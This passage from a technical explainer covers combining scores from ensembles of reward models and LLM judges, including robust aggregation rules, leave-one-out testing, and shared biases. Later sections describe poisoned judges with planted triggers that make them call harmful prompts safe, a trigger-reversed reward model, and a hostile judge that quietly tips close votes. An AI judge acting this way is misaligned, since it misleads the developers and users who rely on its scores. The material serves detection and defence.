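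| Cost once the scores exist | Simple arithmetic | Simple arithmetic for stored responses, new training runs for a trained policy |
| What it shows without labels | That at least one member is wrong about the response, or applies another standard | How much the member matters |
| What labels add | Whether the response is good | Whether the member helps or harms |
| If all members make the same error | No warning | No warning |

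The last row follows from a simple relation in Afrin and Shihab's formulas. Suppose the members' errors have equal variance v and average correlation ρ, and none of the members has an offset of its own. The expected disagreement and the variance of the ensemble's error then always add up to v. For five members:

| Correlation of errors | Expected disagreement | Variance of the ensemble's error |
|---|---|---|
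| 0 | 0.80v | 0.20v |
| 0.5 | 0.40v | 0.60v |
| 0.9 | 0.08v | 0.92v |

As the members' errors become more alike, disagreement shrinks while the ensemble gets worse. If a developer replaced a diverse panel with five near-copies of one judge, disagreement would almost vanish, and the developer might wrongly conclude that the panel had improved. Weight sensitivity would not reveal the problem either, because deviations shrink along with the variance.

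For errors that members don't share, a developer can use disagreement during training and investigate afterwards with weight sensitivity. The leave-one-out test should use the plain mean even if the production system uses a variance penalty. With λ = 0.5, the five-member ensemble picks B, and removing member 5 doesn't change that. Removing member 1, 3 or 4 switches the choice to A, because member 5's high score for A has more weight in the mean of a smaller ensemble. A developer who looked only at changed choices would therefore suspect those three sound members and miss the defective one. Under the plain mean, only removing member 5 changes the choice.

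Disagreement can also help a developer choose which responses to label, since labelling a pair on which all members agree gives little evidence about which member to remove. But a developer who labelled only the pairs on which members disagree would probably never have noticed the assistant's increasing use of lists, so some of the labelled responses should be picked at random from the current policy.

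## When is it better to use a rule that one bad member cannot move?

A robust rule such as the median works better than the mean when extreme scores are nearly always mistakes. It also helps when every member fails occasionally, because there is no single faulty member to remove. It does worse when a member that disagrees with the rest may be right. Robust rules limit the damage on every item and need no labels, but they leave a faulty member in place.

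### Three robust rules

The *median* is the middle score when the scores are sorted, or the average of the middle two if there is an even number of scores. A *trimmed mean* drops the same number of scores from each end and averages the rest. The *geometric median* suits members that rate several qualities at once, such as helpfulness and correctness. Each member's ratings form a point, and the geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the members' points. With a single quality, it is the ordinary median.

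Statisticians compare such rules by their *breakdown point*, the smallest share of corrupted members that can move the result arbitrarily far. The table shows each rule's result on the five-member example, in which four members prefer response B and member 5 gives A a score of 3.0. For the geometric median, each member is a point whose coordinates are its scores for A and B.

| Rule | Score for A | Score for B | Choice | Breakdown point |
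|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 0.56 | A | 1 of 5 |
| Trimmed mean, one per side | 0.53 | 0.63 | B | 2 of 5 |
| Median | 0.50 | 0.60 | B | 3 of 5 |
| Geometric median | 0.52 | 0.65 | B | 3 of 5 |

Raising member 5's score for A from 3.0 to 3 million would change neither the median nor the trimmed mean. As the ensemble grows, the mean's breakdown point shrinks towards zero, because one member is always enough to move the mean arbitrarily far, while the breakdown point of both medians stays at about half.

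A rule with a high breakdown point can still choose the wrong response. Suppose member 4 also fails and gives the same scores as member 5. The trimmed mean is then 1.37 for A and 0.50 for B, so A wins. The median is 0.60 for both, a tie, although all three sound members score B higher. Taking the median of each member's score difference between the two responses breaks the tie in favour of B, by 0.1. With an odd number of members, this amounts to a majority vote, which can produce a cycle when there are three or more candidates, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

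*No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which scores the harmfulness of medical answers by the median of five judges, overstates how well the median protects against bad judges. It argues that with two unreliable judges, the result equals the median of the other three. That holds if one errs upwards and the other downwards. But if the sound judges give 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 and both bad ones give 1.0, the panel's median is 0.6 instead of 0.2. Two bad judges can push the result as far as the highest or lowest score from a sound judge, but no further.

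Robust rules also need the judges' scores to be on a common scale. If five judges differ more in harshness than in their views of quality, the median score comes from the third-harshest judge every time, and the other four have no influence. Subtracting each judge's average score first prevents this.

Robust rules discard useful information when all the members are sound. If five members have independent, normally distributed errors with equal variance, the median's error has 43% higher variance than the mean's. The trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest scores has about 14% higher variance, so it is a precaution that loses little accuracy if the developer expects at most one bad member.

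### A model of judges that sometimes fail

Acharya and colleagues apply these ideas to panels of LLM judges with a method called RoPoLL, which replaces the panel's mean with the geometric median. They use a *contamination model* from robust statistics. For each item, judge i fails with probability αᵢ, and its scores can then come from any distribution. Otherwise, its scores scatter around the truth. The average of the αᵢ must be below one half, because a corrupted majority could produce the same scores that sound judges would give if the truth were different.

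The mean's bias has no upper limit in this model, because one judge's failed scores can miss by any amount. In a panel of five where one judge fails 10% of the time, the failed scores must miss by 50 points to bias the mean by 1 point. A scale of 0 to 4 limits the bias to 0.08, so the lack of an upper limit matters much more for reward models than for judges with a rating scale.

The geometric median's error does have a limit. If all but a share α of the judges are within a distance r of the truth, the geometric median is within

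r·(1 − α)/√(1 − 2α)

of it, wherever the remaining judges are. With one bad judge in five, the factor is 1.03. With two in five it is 1.34, and it grows without limit as α approaches one half.

That limit is useful only if enough judges are close to the truth. The theorem gives a lower bound on the probability that enough of them are, but the bound is weak for small panels. For three judges it never exceeds 31%, even if their errors are independent, and at the correlations measured in the study it gives no guarantee. The evidence for using the method on small panels is therefore mainly experimental.

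### What the injected errors showed

Acharya and colleagues formed four panels of three from their 13 open-weight judges. They then replaced 10% to 50% of the individual scores with bad ones. The main measure was the root-mean-square error against the reference ratings.

| Injected scores | Result |
|---|---|
| Zero on every quality | Geometric median and mean within 0.3 points of each other |
| Mirror image of the true scores | Geometric median and mean within 0.3 points of each other |
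| Lowest or highest mark on each quality, at random | Geometric median better at every rate |
| Truth plus 10 plus an extremely variable random number | Geometric median better by a factor of 10 to 1,000 |
| Truth plus ordinary Gaussian noise | Mean slightly better |

The random extremes imitate "cross-dimensional corruption", the study's term for scores that are each possible alone but far from the truth in combination. With 30% of scores corrupted this way on HelpSteer 2, a panel of three small judges had an error of 1.18 under the geometric median and about 1.45 under the mean. The geometric median's error was about 19% lower with the same judges and the same amount of computation. Taking the median of each quality separately did less well than the geometric median.

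The panel also beat Mistral-Large-3, a single judge with 18 times as many parameters, which had an error of 1.55. Even the plain mean of the small panel's scores did better. But 30% of the large judge's scores were corrupted too, and there were no other judges' scores to offset them.

The geometric median improved most on the mean when scores fell outside the rating scale. With 40% of scores corrupted on HelpSteer 2, the mean's error was about 4,951 and the geometric median's was about 9.2. A range check would catch nearly all of the corrupted scores. For a true rating of 2 on a scale of 0 to 4, about 94% of the injected numbers fall outside the scale, and each response has five ratings. An error of 9.2 is also too large for the result to be useful on that scale. This test supports checking the range of judges' scores first, and it supports the geometric median mainly for reward models, where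 no such check exists.

The small gain against zeros is surprising, since unreadable outputs recorded as zeros are the most common natural failure in the study. The gain is probably small because the panels are small. When each of three judges fails 30% of the time, at least two fail together on 22% of items. If two judges' outputs are recorded as zeros, the geometric median is exactly zero, whereas the mean moves only two thirds of the way there. Random extremes rarely coincide like this. At a failure rate of 3.4%, close to the natural average on HelpSteer 3, two or more independent judges would fail together on only about one item in 300, so the experiment's high failure rates may understate how well the method handles zeros in normal use. Discarding unreadable outputs would be a simpler way to handle them.

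The Gaussian control tested whether robust rules also help against imprecision. The injected scores were the true ratings plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.8, clipped to the scale. All the rules became more accurate as the share of these scores rose, so the injected scores must have been more accurate than the judges' real ones. The mean was slightly more accurate than the other rules, as theory predicts for unbiased noise. Without injected errors, the geometric median's error was typically about 1% higher than the mean's, and at most 6.4% higher.

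Every judge in these experiments was equally likely to fail on any item, so a leave-one-out test would have no single defective judge to find, and removing any judge would only shrink the panel. Robust rules have their clearest advantage over removal in this situation. The experiments provide less evidence about one judge that is always wrong. Acharya and colleagues name a large test on naturally occurring failures as the most important next step.

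### Using the rule's weights as a warning

The geometric median has no general formula, so RoPoLL computes it by repeated weighted averaging, a procedure known as Weiszfeld's algorithm:

1. Start from the mean of the members' scores.
2. Give each member a weight of 1 divided by its distance from the current centre.
3. Take the weighted average of the members' scores as the new centre.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the centre stops moving.

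A small minimum distance prevents division by zero when the centre equals a member's scores. The calculation takes microseconds for a typical panel.

Applied to the five-member example, the algorithm starts at 1.00 for A and 0.56 for B. Member 5 is 2.03 from this centre and the others are between 0.42 and 0.60 from it, so member 5's share of the weight falls from 20% to 5.8%. The new centre is 0.65 for A and 0.63 for B, and A is still slightly ahead. In the next round member 5's share falls to 1.5%, and B takes the lead. The procedure settles with these weights:

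| Member | Distance from the centre | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 32.8% |
| 2 | 0.09 | 20.3% |
| 3 | 0.13 | 13.6% |
| 4 | 0.06 | 32.6% |
| 5 | 2.52 | 0.7% |

The algorithm adjusts the weights using only the scores, so a developer who logs the weights gets a warning signal for each member without extra computation. Acharya and colleagues use the weights only to compute the score, so their value for detecting defective members is untested. A low weight on a single item means little, but a member whose weight is consistently low across items is worth checking against labels.

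An outlier is also easier to spot by its distance from a robust centre, such as the median, than by its distance from the mean, because it pulls the mean towards itself. On response A, member 5 is 2.0 above the mean and the sound members are 0.4 to 0.6 below it, so they appear to be off too. Member 5 is 2.5 from the median, and every other member is within 0.1 of it.

When each member gives only one score, the distances are more useful than the weights. The median of an odd number of scores is always some member's own score, so the algorithm gives that member almost all the weight, and every other member looks suspicious. In either case, the warning shows only that a member disagrees with the others, since member 5 would get the same 0.7% if it were right.

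### How often does the choice of rule matter?

In *DLawBench*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how far the median and mean of real judges' scores differ. Their benchmark tests whether language models can interview a simulated legal client and write a sound memo. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judge each consultation against lists of required questions, facts and legal points. Each score is the share of items satisfied, from 0 to 1, and the panel's score is the median.

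The researchers recalculated 168,383 three-judge observations with a mean instead:

| What the judges scored | Average change | Share changing by more than 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal points addressed | 0.066 | 51.3% |
| Required questions asked | 0.061 | 50.3% |
| Facts covered | 0.037 | 27.3% |
| Claims supported | 0.037 | 28.7% |
| Facts correctly resolved | 0.035 | 25.9% |

The rules differed most on the two measures that required the most professional judgement. These figures show that the choice of rule matters, but not which rule is more accurate, because there were no correct scores to compare against. Changes to single observations may also partly cancel out when averaged into a model's final score.

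Zhang and colleagues prefer the median because the judges decide yes-or-no questions. If two judges give 1 and the third gives 0, the median is 1, while the mean is 0.67, a score that no judge gave. They describe the median as a counterpart of majority voting, but the two can differ when a score covers several questions. Suppose three judges each pass only one of three questions, and each passes a different one. Every judge's score is 1/3, so the median is 1/3, but no question has a majority, so majority voting gives 0. A developer who wants majority decisions should take the vote on each question before calculating the score.

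The benchmark also excludes a judge from scoring models made by its own company, which leaves two judges whose scores are averaged. The five highest-ranked models all come from the three judges' companies, so a single bad judge can move the scores at the top of the leaderboard. Panels that exclude judges this way need a spare judge to keep the median's protection.

### Adversaries who know the truth

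Guo and Kong (2025), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, ask which rule for combining experts' reports is best against the worst possible adversaries. In their main model, n experts each report yes or no about an event. Up to k of them are adversaries who know the true answer, see the honest reports and coordinate their own. The person combining the reports knows k, but not which experts are adversaries, what strategy the adversaries follow, or how the honest experts' errors are correlated.

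The measure of success is *regret*, which is the rule's expected loss minus the loss of an ideal forecaster who sees only the honest reports and knows how they relate to the truth. The best rule has the smallest regret in the worst case. Which rule is best depends on how the loss is defined.

Under absolute loss, the distance between the forecast and the outcome, the best rule is the trimmed mean, which drops the k lowest and k highest reports and averages the rest. With five experts, one of them an adversary, and k = 1, the forecast is 0 for zero or one yes reports, 1/3 for two, 2/3 for three, and 1 for four or five. If yes and no are equally likely beforehand and each honest expert is right 80% of the time, the worst-case regret is 0.27, compared with 0.36 for the plain mean.

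**Squared loss** penalizes confident errors more heavily, so the best rule has the same shape but avoids 0 and 1. In the same example, its forecasts range from 27% to 73%. Even five yes reports produce only 73%, which is less confident than one honest expert would be alone. This rule also requires the event's prior probability and the experts' error rates, which a developer would have to estimate from labelled data.

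The trimmed mean is best only if the share of adversaries is small enough. When both outcomes are equally likely and honest experts are right with probability a in either case, Guo and Kong's condition is that this share is at most 1 − 1/(2a).

| Accuracy of honest experts | Largest share of adversaries |
|---|---|
| 60% | 17% |
| 70% | 29% |
| 80% | 38% |
| 90% | 44% |

Above the limit, the best rule is to ignore the experts and always give the same answer. A panel of five judges that are each right 60% of the time therefore cannot tolerate even one such adversary, although the median's breakdown point is three out of five. The breakdown point describes how far adversaries can move the result, but it doesn't show whether the result is still more useful than a constant answer, as this limit does.

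Guo and Kong tested the rules on 100 image classifiers, each trained on a random part of the same dataset, and added adversaries. When the adversaries always contradicted the honest majority, the squared-loss rule did best, majority vote was close behind, and plain averaging got much worse as the number of adversaries grew. When a few adversaries answered at random, plain averaging beat the squared-loss rule, which was too conservative.

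Their negative results show that, under squared loss, if the prior and the error rates are unknown, no rule has a better worst case than always forecasting 50%, even without adversaries. Probability forecasts are even more fragile. Suppose one expert knows the answer, the others know nothing and say 50%, and a single adversary reports the opposite of the informed expert. Whichever answer is true, the panel's forecasts are one of 100%, one of 0% and the rest at 50%, so no rule that uses only these forecasts can do better than forecasting 50%. A trimmed mean or median would discard both extreme forecasts, including the only informative one.

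### When the outlier may be right

Ignoring lone extreme scores can be a costly mistake. In the five-member example, suppose that either member 5's scores are correct or the other four members' averages are. If member 5 is right with probability v, A's expected advantage over B is

2.8v − 0.15(1 − v),

which is the formula that gave member 5's flip weight of 0.051. The flip weight can therefore be read as a probability. Choosing B is better only if member 5 has less than about a 5% chance of being right, because B gains little if the majority is right and loses a lot if member 5 is. An equal-weight mean acts as though that chance were 20%, and a median ignores it.

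For some outliers, a chance below 5% is realistic. A zero from an unreadable output, for example, contains no judgement. Searching for high scores also makes extreme overratings more likely to be errors, because it selects responses that the members overrate. In the earlier three-response example, suppose the panel consists of the defective member and four identical sound ones. Training against the mean produces exploits in about 22% of responses, while training against the median produces them in 0.0008%, the same rate as removing the defective member.

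A specialist's dissent, unlike a defective member's scores, may be correct. A median would have overruled the Thai bar examiner who marked down answers for omitting the decisive section of the law, without anyone deciding whether that standard was right.

Some information is also present only in the pattern of forecasts. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (Guo, Li and Mu, 2026) gives an example with two weather forecasters. Each is *calibrated*, meaning it rains on a third of the days when that forecaster says 1/3 and two thirds of the days when that forecaster says 2/3.

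| Share of days | Forecaster 1 | Forecaster 2 | Mean forecast | True chance of rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Middle third | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Last third | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

It often rains when the two forecasters disagree and never when they agree. The mean of their forecasts doesn't show whether they disagree, and neither does the median, which equals the mean when there are only two forecasters. Someone with the full record can work out the true chances from each forecaster's calibration.

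Without such a record, the problem can be unsolvable. *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky, 2018) describes two experts who each hold one half of a clue. The two halves together determine the outcome, but each half alone reveals nothing, so both experts always forecast 50%. No rule can recover the outcome from those forecasts. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Chen, Peng and Tang, 2026) shows that knowing how often each expert gives each forecast does not improve this worst case. Every aggregation rule can therefore fail even when all members are honest, unless the developer knows something about how their information is related.

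### The faulty member stays

A leave-one-out test can miss a faulty member when the ensemble uses a robust rule, just as it can with a majority vote. Under the median, A scores 0.50 with or without member 5, and B wins either way. The developer should therefore run the test with a plain mean, as with the variance penalty.

The faulty member also reduces how many other failures the rule can tolerate. With five members, the median stays within the range of the sound members' scores even when any two fail. If one member is always wrong, the median can tolerate only one more failure, and the developer may not notice this until two others fail on the same item. Replacing the faulty member with a sound one restores tolerance for two failures, while removing it leaves four members, whose median tolerates only one.

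## When does a defective member escape detection?

A test that removes one member at a time can miss a defective member if another member makes the same errors. Testing members in groups helps with this. The test can also miss the defect if its items never trigger the errors, in which case different items help. A bias that every member shares is harder to find because the scores alone can't reveal it, whatever the weights.

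### Bad members that hide each other

Suppose member 4 in the five-member example also fails and, like member 5, scores response A at 3.0 and response B at 0.2. Members 1, 2 and 3 still prefer B.

| Members removed | A's lead | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.020 | A |
| 1 or 3 | 1.325 | A |
| 2 | 1.300 | A |
| 4 or 5 | 0.575 | A |
| 4 and 5 | −0.167 | B |

A wins no matter which single member the developer removes, so someone who recorded only the winner would find nothing wrong. This is called *masking*, and it can also hide fragile rankings in the Chatbot Arena votes.

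Adding the effects of single removals doesn't solve the problem. Removing member 4 or member 5 alone lowers A's lead by 0.445, so the predicted lead without both is 1.02 − 0.89 = 0.13, and A would still win. The true lead is −0.167. After one bad member is removed, the other has a quarter of the weight instead of a fifth, so removing it has a larger effect.

*Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) reports the same failure in linear regression, where several published methods add up individual effects in this way. The only method that passed all the paper's tests drops the point with the largest effect, refits the model and repeats. In the example, this procedure removes one of the two bad members in the first round and the other in the second. For one comparison under an equal-weight mean, it always finds the smallest group whose removal flips the choice.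 It can fail under a majority vote, where removing any single judge may change nothing, so the procedure can't tell which judge to drop first.

The alternative is to test every group, and the number of groups grows quickly:

| Members | Single removals | Pairs | Triples | All groups that leave at least one member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| 9 | 9 | 36 | 84 | 510 |
| 20 | 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 1,048,574 |

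A computer can test a million groups from stored scores, but training runs and labels are more expensive. Retraining a policy without each pair from a five-member ensemble takes ten runs, or 30 with three seeds each. With nine judges, removing each member and each pair makes 45 tests, so Holm's method requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/45, or about 0.001. A developer with few labels should probably start with groups of members whose scores are nearly the same, since they are the most likely to mask one another. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) found in simulations that masking was worse when the outliers were close together.

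### Sound members that look bad

Several bad members can also make a sound one look deviant, which statisticians call *swamping*. Suppose five members score a response whose true quality is 5:

| Member | Score | True error | Deviation from the mean | Deviation from the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | −1 | −1.6 | −1 |
| 4 | 7 | +2 | +1.4 | +2 |
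| 5 | 7 | +2 | +1.4 | +2 |

Members 4 and 5 pull the mean up to 5.6, so member 3 is the furthest from it despite being only slightly harsh. Removing member 3 would raise the combined score to 6.0 and increase the error from 0.6 to 1.0. Removing members 4 and 5 instead would reduce the error to 0.33.

Measuring each member's distance from the median identifies the bad members here, though it would not if most of the members were bad. A leave-one-out test against a trusted label also works. Removing either member 4 or member 5 cuts the error to 0.25, so the test would show that both do harm and that member 3 helps.

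Testing groups can also cause swamping. In the original five-member example, where only member 5 is bad, removing any pair that includes member 5 flips the choice. A developer who tested only pairs could conclude that member 1 was also defective. It's better to test single members first, and to blame a group only if no smaller part of it flips the choice when removed.

For large panels, *Multiple Influential Point Detection in High-Dimensional Spaces* (2016) suggests the alternative of deleting many random groups and testing each point against what remains. If 4 of 20 judges are bad and the developer compares a sound judge with random groups of five others, each group has about a 26% chance of containing no bad judge. With twenty groups, at least one is almost certainly clean. But the developer doesn't know which groups are clean, so this approach also depends on most judges being sound.

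### Rare triggers

Ordinary test items don't expose a member with a hidden trigger, whatever its weight. Training a policy against the ensemble may not expose it either, since the policy is unlikely to produce an arbitrary trigger phrase by chance.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a collection of about 800 language models with planted triggers. Their average accuracy on four standard benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of that of models trained without the poisoned examples. Some of the models were safety judges that labelled prompts "safe" or "unsafe". For five of the six base models, the most effective trigger made the judge label 70% to 100% of harmful prompts safe. Without the trigger, the same judges labelled at most 14% of harmful prompts safe.

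The study then tested whether a defender could find the trigger. The defender had the model's weights and knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for, but did not have the training data. One method inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens (words or parts of words) into test prompts and ranked them by how often they caused the misbehaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases, but this overstates a defender's chances because the researchers had put the real trigger on the list. Search methods guided by the model's gradients never found the real trigger, though they did find other strings that caused the misbehaviour.

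No method found every trigger, and some triggers were not words. In one group of models, the trigger was any discussion of a particular person. A failed search can still produce useful evidence. On one poisoned safety judge, 97% of the random tokens changed the verdict, so the defender could not identify the trigger but would have good reason not to use the judge. The models were general language models rather than reward models, but the poisoning method does not seem specific to them.

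### Looking inside a reward model

A developer can also examine a member's internal activity instead of its scores. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) did this with a reward model that other researchers had poisoned by training it on data in which 10% of the examples were bad. A single trigger word in the prompt reverses the model's preference between two responses.

The study used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that translates a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers recorded how these features differed between the two responses in a pair, then trained a small classifier to distinguish ordinary pairs from pairs whose preference the trigger had reversed. On a dataset about harmless behaviour, the classifier was right 92.7% of the time. A similar classifier that used the raw activity was right 54.3% of the time,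 little better than guessing. On questions about facts, the first classifier was right 99.3% of the time and the second 88.7%.

Masking and swamping don't affect this method because it doesn't compare the member with the others. But the researchers trained the classifier on examples that contained the trigger, so the result shows that a developer can recognise a known kind of attack, not that they could discover an unknown one. The researchers report that the method also worked on unseen variants of their attacks, which is encouraging, but those variants are still similar to known attacks.

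False alarms would be another problem. If the classifier wrongly flags 7.3% of ordinary pairs, and one pair in 10,000 contains a trigger, it would raise about 730 false alarms for each pair that contains a trigger. A developer could use it to choose which pairs to inspect or to compare the alarm rates of different members, but not to reject pairs automatically.

The same features can help repair the member. When the researchers suppressed the features the trigger activated, the model preferred the right response in 95.1% of the triggered pairs, up from none. It kept its original preference in 95.6% of ordinary pairs.

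### Hostile members in close contests

A hostile member can do damage without extreme scores. In a five-member mean, changing one member's score gap between two responses by 1 point changes the gap in the mean by 0.2. That is enough to decide a close contest, and a 1-point difference may be well within the members' normal spread. Close contests are probably common in best-of-n selection, where the top few candidates often have similar scores.

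The effect can be large in a majority vote. The earlier panel of five independent judges, each right 80% of the time, is right 94.2% of the time. Suppose one judge knows the truth and the other votes, as the adversaries in Guo and Kong's model do, and votes wrongly whenever the other four split evenly, but otherwise keeps its 80% accuracy. The panel's accuracy then falls to 81.9%. The hostile judge's own accuracy falls to about 68%, which could pass for ordinary weakness.

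Disagreement would not reveal this judge, because whenever it does harm, it casts the deciding vote and so agrees with the panel's decision. A labelled leave-one-out test can still find it if the labels cover close votes. Among 100 random items, the other four judges would split evenly on about 15. A sound fifth judge would be right on about 12 of these, and the hostile one on none. The test procedure described earlier labels only the items on which a member's vote affects the decision, which are the only items where this kind of sabotage can occur. A hostile judge that acted less often would be harder to find but would also do less damage.

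### When every member shares the bias

If all members make the same error, neither disagreement nor a leave-one-out test reveals it, and reweighting can't correct it. For example, if every judge adds half a point for each extra 100 words, a response of quality 6 beats a response of quality 6.5 that is 200 words shorter, by 7 points to 6.5, under any weights.

If the judges favoured length to different degrees, some set of weights could cancel the bias, perhaps with negative weights for the worst judges. But the developer would first have to know which judges favour length. Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, prove that scores alone may not contain this information. Their theorem describes the judges' scores for an item as

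x = uq + vc,

where x is the list of scores, q is the item's quality and c is a superficial feature such as length. The list u gives each judge's response to quality, and v gives each judge's response to length. Both q and c follow independent normal distributions with the same variance, and u and v have length one and are at right angles. The theorem shows that rotating u and v together produces a different pair of lists that explains the scores equally well.

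Four made-up judges show what this means. Judges 1 and 2 always agree, judges 3 and 4 always agree, and there is no correlation between the two pairs. If q and c have variance 1, at least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Judges 1 and 2 report | Judges 3 and 4 report | Weights that recover quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four reward quality, but one pair likes length and the other dislikes it | (q + c)/2 | (q − c)/2 | Equal |
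| Only judges 1 and 2 track quality | q/√2 | c/√2 | All on judges 1 and 2 |
| Only judges 3 and 4 track quality | c/√2 | q/√2 | All on judges 3 and 4 |

In every row, each judge's scores have a variance of 1/2 and the correlations are the same, so a developer could collect a million scores without learning which row is true. If the third row were true, the best weights for the second row would produce a score that measures only length. A more sophisticated method of calculating weights from these scores can't help, because its input is identical in all three cases.

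Part of this result depends on the distributions being normal. With other distributions, statistical methods can sometimes separate the two factors, but the scores still don't show which factor is quality.

Labels show which factor is quality, but they can't supply information that the judges lack. In Kohli's tests, aggregation methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and a simulated panel with independent errors, even when they had access to the correct labels.

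### Changing the input instead of the weights

Shin and Sala solve this by changing a superficial feature of a response, but not its quality, and seeing which judges change their scores. In the four-judge example, the developer could make the responses longer without improving them. If only judges 3 and 4 changed their scores, the second row would be the right explanation.

VoirDire, named after the questioning of potential jurors, turns this idea into a way of setting weights:

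1. **Make pairs.** Change the formatting, length or order of some responses, using either a fixed rule or a language model. Automatic checks reject rewrites that, for example, change a number.
2. **Record the shifts.** Have every judge score both versions. For each pair, subtract the original scores from the new ones to get a list of shifts, d.
3. **Combine the shifts.** Calculate the matrix G, whose entry for judges i and j is the average of dᵢdⱼ over all pairs. The diagonal shows how strongly each judge reacts, and the other entries show which judges react together.
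4. **Adjust the scores.** Replace each list of scores x with x − αGx/λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of G and α is between 0 and 1. This shrinks the patterns of scores that the rewrites affected most.
5. **Choose the weights.** Find the weights w that maximise

Var(w·x) / (wᵀGw + ρ|w|²),

using the adjusted scores.

The numerator is the variance of the combined score across items, which keeps the method from choosing weights that give every item the same score. The term wᵀGw is the average squared shift in the combined score caused by the rewrites, so the method penalises weights that make the score sensitive to them. The last term penalises large weights.

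The method calculates G without first subtracting the average shift, because that shift can itself be the bias. For example, if a judge gives every longer response exactly one extra point, subtracting the average shift would hide the bias.

Shin and Sala tested VoirDire on 12 datasets. In six, 11 judges gave numerical scores, and in the other six, 20 judges chose between two options. All the judges were open-weight models with at most 14 billion parameters. The table compares VoirDire with the best of the other aggregation methods on seven of the datasets.

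| Dataset | Measure | Best other method | VoirDire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | Average error, scale of 1 to 5 | 0.694 | 0.508 |
| HelpSteer2 | Average error, scale of 0 to 4 | 0.981 | 0.951 |
| ASSET | Average error, scale of 0 to 100 | 27.63 | 26.93 |
| RewardBench 2 | Accuracy | 60.5% | 65.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | Accuracy | 59.6% | 64.6% |
| LIAR2 | Accuracy | 67.8% | 68.6% |
| CivilComments | Accuracy | 74.7% | 73.9% |

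VoirDire did best on 11 of the 12 datasets. Its largest gains were a 26.8% reduction in error on Yelp and 5.3 points of accuracy on RewardBench 2, and its average gains were 7.4% and 2.2 points. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, it did worse than CARE-SVD, a method meant to infer shared biases from the scores alone. On HelpSteer3, its gain of 1.8 points was smaller than the variation in the best rival's results across random splits of the data.

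These gains also required labels. The rewrites can be made without them, but Shin and Sala used a labelled validation set, 10% to 15% of each dataset, to choose two to six kinds of rewrite from as many as 53. On RewardBench 2, leaving out the most useful kind lowered accuracy by 15.1 points. A plain average uses no labels, so the comparison with it doesn't isolate the benefit of the rewrites.

The shifts may be more useful than the final weights for detecting a bad member. Shin and Sala divided each judge's typical shift by the spread of its ordinary scores. Judges with larger values tended to agree less with human ratings, although how strongly varied between datasets. A developer can calculate this number without labels and can use it to identify a biased judge even if every other judge has the same bias.

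VoirDire reduces a bias but does not eliminate it. When GPT-4 rewrote answers with richer formatting, the plain average of ten judges' scores changed by 0.51 points on a scale of 1 to 10, and VoirDire's combined score changed by 0.30. For added references, the changes were 0.33 and 0.23. The developer also has to think of the right features to test. In this experiment, testing other kinds of formatting change instead kept 72% to 81% of the benefit, but a completely unexpected bias could remain.

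A rewrite that changes the quality of a response causes a different problem, because the method then penalises judges whose scores correctly reflect the change. Adding more pairs doesn't correct this error, since it only makes the estimate of the wrong quantity more precise.

### Different weaknesses in different reward models

Changing the input can also expose defects that members don't share. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) tested five process reward models in *EST-PRM*. They altered 4,687 solutions by adding redundant steps, reordering steps, or inserting confident words such as "clearly". These changes were meant to leave correctness unchanged.

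The models had different weaknesses. Reordering hurt Math-Shepherd most, lowering the correlation between its scores and correctness by 0.152, from only 0.381. Redundant steps had the strongest effect on Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, raising its score by more than 10% on 47.6% of the solutions.

Redundant steps can raise a score when a model averages over all the steps, because a restatement that scores above the current average pulls it up. For example, adding two restatements that score 0.8 to four steps that average 0.5 raises the average to 0.6. An ensemble containing both kinds of model would disagree more on the altered solutions than on the originals, and a leave-one-out test on the altered solutions could then show which member was responsible. In a human check, about 11% of the reordered solutions were invalid, mostly because a step no longer followed from earlier ones, so a developer should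 check that altered solutions are still valid before blaming a model for reacting to the changes.

### Judges that miss the same false claims

Judges can also share errors that don't involve style. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) asked three small judges from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families to accept or reject short factual claims without looking anything up. Half the claims were true, and the researchers had made the other half false by changing a number or a name.

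The judges tended to miss the same corruptions. The average correlation between their misses was 0.402 for numbers and 0.368 for names. Zhou and Lin also counted how often all three judges accepted a false claim, using only claims that GPT-4o had correctly rejected to ensure the errors were detectable.

| Corruption | All three judges accepted it | Expected if errors were independent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
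| Number | 15.9% | 5.1% | 3.13 |
| Name | 3.1% | 0.17% | 18.13 |

The ratio for names is larger because the expected rate is so small, but shared errors on numbers were about five times as common. The ratio was 54.55 in a third group of corruptions, apparently based on a single claim out of 296. A developer should therefore look at both the ratio and the rate.

When all three judges accept a false claim, any set of positive weights accepts it too. Checking only the claims on which the judges disagree misses these errors. The majority accepted 42.7% of the claims with a false number. Checking every disagreement against a reliable source lowered this to 20.1%, the share that all three judges had accepted.

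JuryProbe instead uses a labelled sample to test whether the panel's agreement is trustworthy. If the judges' misses overlap too much, the same judges recheck every claim the majority accepted, this time with a trusted reference. Rechecking reduced the acceptance of false claims to zero for both numbers and names. Zhou and Lin point out that the improvement comes from the references, while the diagnostic only determines when to use them. The panel still rejected many true claims because the method never rechecks rejections.

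The references made this an easy test, since each one directly contradicted the corrupted claim. Harder tests gave more mixed results:

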